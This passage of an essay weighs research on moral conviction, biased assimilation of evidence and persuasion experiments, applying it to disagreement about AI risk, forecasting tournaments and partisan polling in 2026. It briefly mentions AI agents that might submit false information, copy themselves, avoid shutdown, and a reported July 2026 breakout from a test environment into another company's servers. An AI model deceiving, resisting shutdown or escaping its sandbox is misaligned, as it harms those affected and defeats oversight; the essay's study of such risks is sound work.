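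The effect came mainly from people rating welcome evidence more highly the more they moralized the issue, rather than from their judging unwelcome evidence more harshly. If the same is true of AI, Omar's main weakness would be accepting a poor report of an agent misbehaving, and an enthusiast's would be accepting a poor report of an AI-designed medicine.

Overweighting some evidence can distort beliefs as badly as underweighting other evidence. Suppose Omar starts at 10% and reads five alarming reports and five reassuring ones. Each deserves a likelihood ratio of 2 in its own direction, so they should cancel out. If he gives the alarming ones a ratio of 3 and weighs the reassuring ones correctly, he ends at 46%. He hasn't dismissed any evidence, so he would probably find his mistake hard to notice.

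*Seeing the same evidence differently* also found little sign that the bias extended to people's general attitudes towards science and scientists, even among those with the strongest convictions.

Some research seems to favour the view that moral conviction sharpens updating. Heddy, Lombardi and Danielson (2022), in *The Moral Side of the Climate Crisis*, asked students whether acting on climate change was a moral imperative. Of those students, 268 thought so and 80 took no position. Students with stronger convictions reported deeper learning and more engagement, and they found the scientific model of climate change more plausible. But that model supported what these students already felt they should do, so they would tend to accept it whether they studied it carefully or habitually accepted whatever suited them.

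Evidence that doesn't suit people's convictions is a better test. *Misreading the data* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which people strongly committed to gender equality were more likely to trust rigorous studies that showed bias against women, which counts in favour of conviction. They were also more likely to infer discrimination where the evidence showed none.

Bayes (2022), in *Moral Convictions and Threats to Science*, argued that people tend to find fault with unfavourable information and accept favourable information less critically, and that moral conviction may make this worse. Bayes (2023), in *The Role of Moral Conviction in Shaping Public Attitudes About Science*, examined three issues: combating climate change, labelling genetically modified food, and developing gene-editing therapies. People with strong moral conviction were harsher about people who disagreed with them and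 about scientific evidence against their position, but that evidence still persuaded them.

These findings conflict with those of the 2026 experiment less than they seem to. A gap between how people rate welcome and unwelcome evidence can arise because they overrate the welcome evidence or because they underrate the unwelcome evidence, and the reason may differ between issues. Like Lena, someone can also discount a report and still update in the right direction. They can even update correctly on a study they think is probably worthless.

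### When a low rating is reasonable

In the classic experiment on biased assimilation, published in 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they don't. Both sides were more convinced by the study that agreed with them and were better at finding flaws in the other. Many psychologists took this as proof of bias.

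People should be more suspicious of a result that conflicts with what they have good reason to believe. If a thermometer reads 30°C on a snowy morning, it is probably broken, and it isn't biased to say so. This makes bias hard to detect, because a person who wants a conclusion to be true and a person who has good grounds for expecting it to be true may react to a surprising study in exactly the same way. Psychologists call this the problem of observational equivalence.

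Suppose that half of all studies of AI agents are sound and always reach the right answer, and the other half are worthless and reach it 50% of the time by chance. A new study finds that an agent is safe. Omar, who was 90% sure that the agent was dangerous, should now think there is only a 17% chance that the study is sound. An enthusiast who was 90% sure that the agent was safe should put that chance at 64%. If a researcher asked them to rate the study, they would look badly biased, even though both had updated correctly.

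Yet both should respond to the study's finding in the same way. A finding of "safe" is three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is dangerous, so Omar's estimate of the probability of danger should fall from 90% to 75%, and the enthusiast's from 10% to just under 4%. Both would lower their estimates while disagreeing about whether the study was any good. Some of Bayes's participants, who criticized the evidence but were persuaded by it anyway, may have done something similar. Their harsher view of people who disagreed with them is more difficult to excuse, since it isn't a judgment about the evidence.

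The psychologist Ben Tappin came to doubt that experiments of this kind settle much. His doctoral thesis, *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation* (Tappin, 2018), includes *The Heart Trumps the Head*, a paper on whether people favour news that suits the political outcome they want. After six studies of bias in political beliefs, he concluded that people's desires and political identities possibly bias their beliefs, but that the evidence was "relatively undiagnostic", meaning that it is about as likely to appear whether or not people are biased (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Tappin argues that before calling people biased, researchers must specify how an unbiased person would respond and show that people systematically depart from that response.

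### Ways to separate bias from expectation

One method is to choose welcome and unwelcome claims that people find equally believable. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015) asked 40 Dutch students how offensive and credible they found 18 statements. The researchers then wrote short reports of invented studies supporting some of these statements, and 101 people rated the reports online. One offensive report concluded that men are more successful than women because they are more motivated and have greater cognitive capacities. A harmless one concluded that eating pizza every day increases the chances of immunity to flu.

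The offensive reports scored lower than the harmless ones on all five questions. For example, when people rated how well researchers had conducted the studies on a five-point scale, the offensive reports scored 3.36 and the harmless ones 3.76. In a second study, paying people to be accurate didn't reduce the bias.

The matching was loose, though. The students had rated the three offensive claims in the first study 1.65 for credibility on average, and the three harmless ones 2.41. Most of that difference came from one harmless claim that the students found quite believable, that a regular breakfast helps people keep a healthy weight. So ordinary doubt could explain some of the gap between the ratings. The payments don't rule this out, because money wouldn't change the mind of someone who honestly doubted a claim.

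Another method is to vary only a study's conclusion. *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery* (Clark, Kerry, Tetlock and colleagues, 2025) used this method in five experiments with 7,040 people. One abstract, presented to participants as a conference submission, reported that liberals were much less willing than conservatives to change their beliefs in response to unwelcome evidence. Other participants read the same abstract with the words "liberals" and "conservatives" swapped.

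In the first experiment, with 397 people, participants who found an abstract offensive were much more likely to think that data could never answer its question (correlations between 0.63 and 0.70). They were hardly more likely to find it confusing, and for one abstract they were slightly less likely to. Across all five experiments, offended participants were more likely to endorse contradictory complaints, such as that the findings were both preposterous and old news, or that the researchers were both unintelligent and crafty manipulators.

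These contradictions are better evidence of bias than low ratings are. A strong and reasonable prior could justify calling a finding preposterous, but not also calling it old news. The participants may have agreed with every criticism because they were annoyed, much as people may use a danger scale to express disapproval of a mother. That would still be bias in how they rated the research, but their ratings don't show how far they moved towards its conclusion. The experiments also measured offence, which people can feel without holding a moral conviction about the issue.

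Researchers can also assign people to a side at random, so that nobody starts out better informed about their own side. *Randomly assigned to Team Spain, people still believed biased facts about it* (2026) describes an experiment that used assigned identities instead of real politics and still found a bias. This is good evidence that motives matter as well as information. But being put on a team is much weaker than holding a moral conviction, which researchers can't assign as easily.

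### Judging a study before seeing its result

The most promising design asks some people to judge a study's quality before they learn its result and others after. Celniker and Ditto (2024) used it in *Of preferences and priors*, which reports four experiments with 4,010 people. The first group can't mark a study down for its result, so their ratings show what people with the same opinions as the second group think of the method alone. Any difference between the two groups must come from seeing the result.

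The experiments come from Jared Celniker's dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022). In two of them, participants read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states. Only one state in each pair had the death penalty. That state had a lower murder rate in eight of the ten pairs, and the study concluded that executions deter violent crime. Participants answered questions about the study's quality, such as whether ten pairs were enough and how well murder rates measure violent crime. The table gives their average ratings, from 1 to 7, in the larger of these two experiments.

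| Belief beforehand that the death penalty deters crime | Rated the study before seeing its result | Rated it after |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Above average | 5.19 | 5.32 |

Before they saw the result, sceptics and believers gave the method almost the same rating. Afterwards, sceptics lowered their rating by more than a point, while believers hardly changed theirs. Across the four experiments, most of the bias came from marking down unwelcome results. This seems to conflict with *Seeing the same evidence differently*, but both findings could hold if people in general mark down unwelcome evidence and moral conviction makes them more generous towards evidence they like.

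Celniker and Ditto found that both what people wanted and what they expected biased their ratings. In this experiment, supporting the death penalty and believing that it works each affected ratings separately, although most of their influence overlapped.

The design doesn't fully solve the problem of observational equivalence. Before learning the result of the imaginary study of AI agents, Omar and the enthusiast would both have given it a 50% chance of being sound. Afterwards, Omar would have given it 17% and the enthusiast 64%. They would look biased in a blinded experiment that asked this question, even though neither made a mistake. Celniker addresses this by asking about particular features of the method, such as sample size. A surprising result may be a sign of a hidden flaw, but a sample of ten pairs of states is the same size whatever the result.

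Most of Celniker's questions meet that standard, but one asked how valid people would find the results, and a reader could reasonably lower that rating after an unlikely finding. He averaged all eight questions, so a little of the gap may be legitimate, but probably not much, because answers to the eight questions tended to be correlated. The experiments are strong evidence that some people let a result change their view of a method.

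The evidence about moral conviction is more limited. Celniker measured it with two questions like Skitka's, and this experiment had enough participants to look for an effect. Among people who knew the result, each extra point of support for the death penalty, on a seven-point scale, raised the rating of the study by 0.32 points if their conviction was strong and by 0.17 if it was weak. The gap between the firmest opponents and the firmest supporters was therefore about 1.9 points among people with strong convictions and 1.0 among people with weak ones.

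The difference is in the direction Inzlicht would expect. But the proper test must also account for people who rated the study blind, and that test did not rule out chance (p = 0.16). The evidence was weaker still when the analysis used people's belief that executions work instead of their support for them (p = 0.33). If the first result reflects the true size of the effect, a study would need about four times as many people, roughly 3,700, to have a good chance of detecting it. So results from the best available design for separating bias from expectation suggest that moral conviction worsens the bias, but they don't confirm it.

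The same experiment also shows that a biased rating may have little effect on belief. After reading the study, sceptics who had rated it blind raised their belief in deterrence by roughly 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, and sceptics who already knew the result when they rated it raised theirs by roughly 1.1. Some of the increase in both groups probably has nothing to do with the evidence, because people who start near the bottom of a scale are likely to give a higher answer the second time. The sceptics who knew the result marked the study down by more than a point but updated only about a quarter of a point less, which fits with Bayes's finding that convinced people complain about evidence and accept it anyway.

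Rating a study blind therefore does little to reduce disagreement. It made people find unwelcome results more credible, but in most of Celniker's experiments it didn't significantly increase how much they changed their minds. He doesn't know why, but suggests that people who have just judged a method impartially may feel entitled to dismiss the result. He also cites research in which people said they ought to hide potentially biasing information from themselves, but very few did when they had the chance.

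The bias was weaker when Celniker's participants read about trigger warnings, notices that a text may distress its readers. In another experiment, participants read that either liberals or conservatives are more biased, and the two groups were about equally biased in judging the claim. People who were more confident in their opinion beforehand showed more bias. This is a reason to measure confidence as well as moral conviction, since the two often go together.

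### Confidence and moral labels

In a University of Chicago dissertation, *The Role of Moral Conviction in Neural, Attentional, and Metacognitive Processes*, Cao (2026) examined the link between conviction and confidence. Participants chose between two answers to factual questions, some about issues that people often moralize, such as capital punishment, and others about issues that they usually don't, such as whether to binge-watch a series or spread out the episodes. Cao found that people were more confident about the issues they moralized but no more accurate.

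Most people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, which helps them notice when they should check something. The link between confidence and accuracy was especially weak when the facts conflicted with a belief that participants strongly moralized, so doubt does little to help people in that position notice their mistakes.

Overconfidence can look like discounting evidence. Someone who is 90% sure that AI agents are dangerous, when their evidence justifies only 70%, will still be too worried even after weighing a reassuring report correctly.

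Another of Cao's studies tracked where people looked while they made decisions about political issues. Moral conviction drew their attention and sped up their decisions. But when they opposed a position they moralized, they decided more slowly and cautiously and looked at the options more often. This somewhat supports the idea that people pay closer attention when they think something important is at stake. But if they slow down only for positions they dislike, they will check claims unevenly, as Omar did when he checked only the reassuring claims about AI.

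All of these studies measured moral conviction instead of creating it, so something else that people with strong moral convictions have in common might explain the results. They may know more about the issue, for instance, or have argued about it more often. Andrew Luttrell, Richard Petty and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 by leading some participants to think that an attitude they already held had a moral basis, and others to think that the same attitude had a non-moral basis. In two experiments, people who thought their attitude had a moral basis changed it less after reading a persuasive message.

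This is good evidence that seeing an attitude as moral can itself make it harder to change. However, the experiments measured changes in attitude and didn't test whether people misjudged probabilities. Like Omar, someone with a moral objection to testing agents on strangers could accept every fact in a reassuring message and still oppose the tests.

In an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans, Barron, Becker and Huck measured factual beliefs directly and found that thinking about moral values changed them in ways that depended on people's political leanings. Like Liu and Ditto's experiment with essays on the death penalty, this one is better evidence about people's initial beliefs than about how they weigh new evidence.

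### The missing experiment

None of these studies seems to have been about AI risk. The closest subject is probably gene editing, another new technology with disputed dangers. Most of the detailed evidence is about the death penalty, on which many people settled their opinions long ago, while many people's opinions about AI are only a few years old. Moral conviction might therefore matter less for AI because people have less to defend, or more because they have less knowledge to temper their feelings.

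An experiment on AI could meet Tappin's demand for a clear standard by using evidence whose strength everybody knows. Researchers could pick an AI agent they had already tested thoroughly and ask participants how likely it is to have submitted false information to a website during the tests. Participants would then learn the verdict of an automated checker that is right three times out of four, whether or not the agent is guilty. The correct likelihood ratio is 3, so somebody who starts at 60% should go up to 82% if the checker says the agent is guilty and down to 33% if it says innocent.

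The researchers would also measure moral conviction and confidence beforehand, and ask separately what rules people want. If moralizing impedes updating, critics with strong convictions who start at 60% will stay well above 33% when the checker clears the agent, and enthusiasts with strong convictions won't raise their estimates enough when it doesn't. If moralizing sharpens updating, both groups will end up closer to the correct figures than people with weak convictions. If it mostly affects commitment, both groups will differ from other people only in their views on the rules.

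To test whether moral conviction is the cause, the researchers could use Luttrell's method and tell a random half of the participants that their view of AI rests on moral values. Judging by Celniker's results, they would need several thousand people.

Real evidence about AI doesn't come with a known error rate, and people who weigh a checker's verdict correctly may still dismiss a safety report because they distrust the company that paid for it. A second part of the experiment could therefore use real reports on an AI system and ask half the participants to judge a report's methods before they learn its findings. Some participants should read a report that finds danger and others a report that uses the same method but finds none. A study that used only reassuring reports could detect bias among AI's critics but not among its enthusiasts.

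## Whether arguments about AI risk change people's estimates

Some researchers have measured how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, before and after those people encounter arguments about it. None seems to have also measured moral conviction, so their results can't show whether it makes people resist evidence. They do show how far people's estimates move when the arguments are mostly factual and nobody is accusing anybody, which is the comparison needed to judge whether moralizing is to blame for the stalemate over AI risk.

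### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both times.

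The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose among seven ranges, so the median moved up by only one range, from 40–60% to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Someone who goes from 50% to 57% has treated the whole evening as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, less than the 1.5 that Lena gave to one report about a false police tip.

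Soares's material was mainly factual, because he was arguing about what superhuman AI would do, though his conclusion that nobody should build it is a policy stance with an obvious moral side. Stances also shifted a little, with the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rising from 73% before the talk to 85% afterwards.

How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. The table omits one person who had heard nothing.

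| Had heard about AI risk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern could reflect good updating, since people who already knew the arguments shouldn't count them twice. But newcomers may also be easier to sway, and a confident sceptic might have moved them just as far the other way. The expert row is weak evidence because it covers only two people.

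Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave about the same estimates as people who had heard little. This is puzzling, because if such arguments permanently raised newcomers' estimates by 12 points, those who had already heard them should have started higher. Perhaps the effect fades, as Coppock found with other political messages, or perhaps the people who had heard more about AI risk had also heard good replies. Newcomers who attend a talk on extinction may also be unusually worried to begin with. Among AI experts, however, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned.

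The survey had no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. People who see the same question again an hour later may guess that the organisers hope for a higher number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and note that the answers were anonymous. Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign of genuine belief updating, but a persuasive speaker would probably raise both whether or not his arguments were sound.

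### Headlines and articles

Experiments with control groups have found smaller or less specific effects. Many critics of AI companies say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. This moral accusation depends on a factual claim, which *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines were factual in form, and ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the same newspaper style.

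Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, ratings rose by 0.31, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the problem, so people might have given higher ratings because they learned that AI could cause it, without thinking that it would. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

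They found no consistent sign of distraction. In the first experiment, existential headlines even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment was the exception. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that result was borderline after correction and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

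*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence is about individuals. A government or foundation with a fixed budget could neglect present harms in favour of speculative ones even if no voter did.

Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In a survey experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, and some of them also read one of two mock news articles of roughly 400 words. The optimistic article described better diagnoses, safer streets and personalised teaching. The pessimistic one covered the same topics but described errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. Participants then rated AI's expected effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). The optimistic article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the pessimistic one lowered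 it by 0.80. The pessimistic article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, but the optimistic one didn't reduce it.

These articles combined factual predictions with emotive language, so the researchers couldn't tell which part had the effect. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but couldn't filter the control group this way because it had nothing to read. The two article groups ended up with 829 and 877 people, and the control group with 1,330. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the article groups kept only people willing to read 400 words. An earlier experiment with one-sentence messages found a much smaller effect. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message and 55% among those who read that AI could end humanity.

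None of these experiments asked for a percentage. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, did so in a set of polls it describes as small and scrappy. In the main poll, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered. They then read one argument and gave a new estimate. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, with 20% of people raising their estimate, 15% lowering it and the rest not changing it.

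Even that small rise is hard to interpret, because one of the arguments was a decoy, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it among the more compelling arguments, though it was one of the worst at raising estimates. In an early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them, often while saying that they found the argument fairly compelling. Only 40 people took part in that round's comparison, but the result suggests that one-sided tests may mislead, because the public rarely hears the argument that AI could cause extinction without somebody disputing it.

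### Forecasters who argued for months

People who read a headline in a survey have little reason to think hard, but participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, had several. The 169 forecasters were specialists in fields such as AI and biology, or "superforecasters", people who have made unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. They discussed their forecasts in teams using factual arguments, wrote out their reasoning, and could win prizes for explanations that helped others.

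Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that AI specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's estimates during a four-month forecasting tournament. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for specialists and about 2% for superforecasters. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

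Some participants later complained that many of their teammates had hardly joined in. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more committed group. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design the inquiry jointly. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on it and the worried specialists 31.

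In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups were much further apart than in the tournament because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed.

The worried group moved much more than the sceptics in percentage points, but the two groups moved by similar amounts in odds. The worried group went from 1:3 to 1:4 and the sceptics from about 1:1,000 to about 1:830, so each group's odds moved toward the other's by a factor of 1.2 or 1.3. The worried group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics', down from about 330 times. The discussion may have contributed little even to this modest convergence, since many participants didn't credit their changes to arguments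 made during the project. The median of a group of 11 is also just one person's answer.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, and they agreed on a good deal. The worried group put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 at 88%, and the sceptics put it at 90%. They also gave similar odds, 40% and 30%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years. They disagreed mostly about how quickly AI would change the world. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

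This reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived on their continent. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

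The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between typical opponents by only about 1.2 points.

The figure is so low partly because people have already allowed for the news they expect. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is an 80% chance that testers will find these abilities. If they do, she goes up to 23%, and if they don't, she drops to 8%. The average of those two numbers, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, must be 20%, because if she expected her estimate to rise, it should already be higher. A sceptic who went from 0.12% to 1% after the same finding would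 have multiplied his estimate by about eight, but the two would still be 22 points apart.

### Events and the newer forecasts

Forecasters have since changed their views on AI more than they did while arguing. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between them. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

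This question is about impact, which could be good or bad, so the answers don't show that the two groups now agree about risk. The most likely cause of the change is what AI systems did in the meantime. Respondents in spring 2026 also forecast how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 before the survey closed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems that month.

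The newest risk forecasts date from May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

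It also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62%, and the public at 35%. So although superforecasters were sceptical about extinction, they thought serious harm from AI was likely.

### Stalemate without moral language

The forecasters stayed in the conversation, explained themselves, and understood the other side, as critics of moralizing recommend, yet they hardly converged. So when two camps shout about AI on social media and fail to agree, the shouting isn't necessarily the cause. Different starting points can keep people disagreeing for a long time, as they did with Ruth and Tom.

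These projects don't show that moralizing is harmless, because none of them compared a civil exchange with an accusatory one, in which people might have moved further apart. Participants who wrote politely could also have had moral convictions. The Forecasting Research Institute found many of its worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible, so some of them probably saw reducing AI risk as a moral duty. A commenter on the institute's summary argued that such people have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters might also resist changing their minds, to protect a reputation for not falling for alarming stories.

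Small shifts are also normal when experts argue. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had worked with their opponents on subjects other than AI whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported that someone had, 24% that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is useful knowledge that a before-and-after number would not capture.

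### Concern and calibration

Most of the studies of the public measured whether people became more concerned, but concern can rise while beliefs get less accurate. Suppose today's evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a talk moves Tom's estimate from 1% to 5% and a Harvard audience member's from 50% to 57%. Both are now more concerned, but Tom has moved closer to 10% and the other listener has moved further away.

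The Harvard audience's average estimate after the talk was 57%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, which did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded, gave a median of 5%. The difference in wording explains some of that gap but probably not most of it, so at least one of the groups is likely to be badly wrong, and the surveys don't show which. It is also unclear whether headlines that raise ratings by a quarter of a point help readers, since that depends on whether they had been underestimating or overestimating the danger.

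People can also become more concerned about AI, or do more about it, without thinking a catastrophe is more likely. Similarly, the extra petition signatures came mainly from people who were already in favour. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested how well messages mobilize people, which is different from changing their estimates of the risk.

The percentages people give are also often unstable. In the AI Impacts polls, people gave substantially lower estimates when they clicked on a range than when they typed a number or moved a slider. In a public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed the wording and examples. If estimates can change that much without any evidence about AI, a rise of one or two points after an argument is hard to tell from noise.

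A single number also doesn't show how much a person knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die whose faces you have only partly seen. You know that one side has a star and that three more might, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET argues that most of our uncertainty about AI risk similarly comes from ignorance more than randomness, and suggests reporting both the lower and upper figures. In the Harvard data, only the question about confidence would distinguish an attendee who answers 50% because she has no idea from one who answers 50% after years of study. Raising a newcomer's confidence within an hour may therefore be the less welcome of the talk's two effects.

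### What to check estimates against

Researchers can't wait until 2100 to see which forecasts of AI risk were right, and no one would be left to check a correct forecast of human extinction. They have therefore tried several other ways to evaluate the forecasts.

The simplest way to check the forecasts is to score the same people on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. On three other AI benchmarks, specialists had also given the actual results two to three and a half times as much probability as superforecasters had. The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour.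 That would be overwhelming evidence if the questions were independent, but rapid improvement in language models drove all four results.

The specialists did worse on other questions. They expected too much from green technology, for example, and overall the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. So far, then, forecasting accuracy doesn't show which camp to trust about extinction. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

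A second substitute is a smaller harm that would happen sooner. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happened by 2050, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Combined with their overall estimates, this implies roughly a one in three chance of such a disaster by 2035. A decade without one would be mild evidence that they had been too worried, and the public's estimate of 35% for the whole period to 2050 would look more accurate. But a disaster of that size would be weak evidence about extinction, as the Philadelphia tip was.

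The tournament's organisers also rewarded people for predicting how other forecasters would answer the long-run questions. These predictions show whether people understand their opponents, but they can't reveal a mistake that everybody shares. They are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its account of the expert panel's first results, after a reader showed that it had presented answers to a question of this kind as ordinary probabilities.

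The most useful check for a study of moralizing is probably whether people update as they said they would. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of AI assuming particular evaluation results. Researchers can collect such forecasts, wait for the real results, and compare people's new estimates with the ones they gave in advance, without needing to know the true risk.

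The panel's newest forecasts allow a version of this test. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Ignoring the cases in between, her overall estimate should be 3.6% if she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If the events of 2026 persuade her that this chance is now 60%, her overall estimate should rise to 6.8%. Leaving it at 3.6% would be inconsistent with her own forecasts, whether or not a catastrophe eventually happens.

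Omar and an AI enthusiast could each write down in advance how particular evidence would change their estimates of AI risk, then check whether they followed through. If Omar wrote that a clean result from a tough evaluation would halve his estimate, but then found reasons to leave it alone, that would be much better evidence of biased assimilation than his worry is. An enthusiast who had promised to double his estimate if AI agents ever broke out of a test environment and into another company's servers would have had to do so in July 2026, when this happened.

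## Whether AI risk has become a partisan question

So far, Omar and the AI enthusiast have had no party. Most Americans lean towards one, and American politicians now take positions on AI, so voters may disagree about the risk because they listen to different politicians. If Democrats and Republicans are moving apart on AI risk, the cause could be moral conviction or party cues, such as a president's speeches.

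### The polls of autumn 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. They disagreed more about other goals, with Republicans caring more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats more about the environment (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

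YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar partisan gap on a different question. In its September 18–21 poll for The Economist, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15, a few days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that 63% saw "a real possibility" of AI destroying humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that this 63% was made up of 17% who called it almost certain, 20% who called it a significant risk and 26% who called it a moderate one. The published results are split by 2024 presidential vote, not by party.

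The table adds two questions from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

| What people said (dates in September 2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| They approve of Trump's handling of AI policy (15–16) | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| AI's risks are very serious (18–21) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (24–28) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI development should pause (13–15; Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
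| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (13–15; Harris and Trump voters) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (15–16) | 80% | 73% | 7 |

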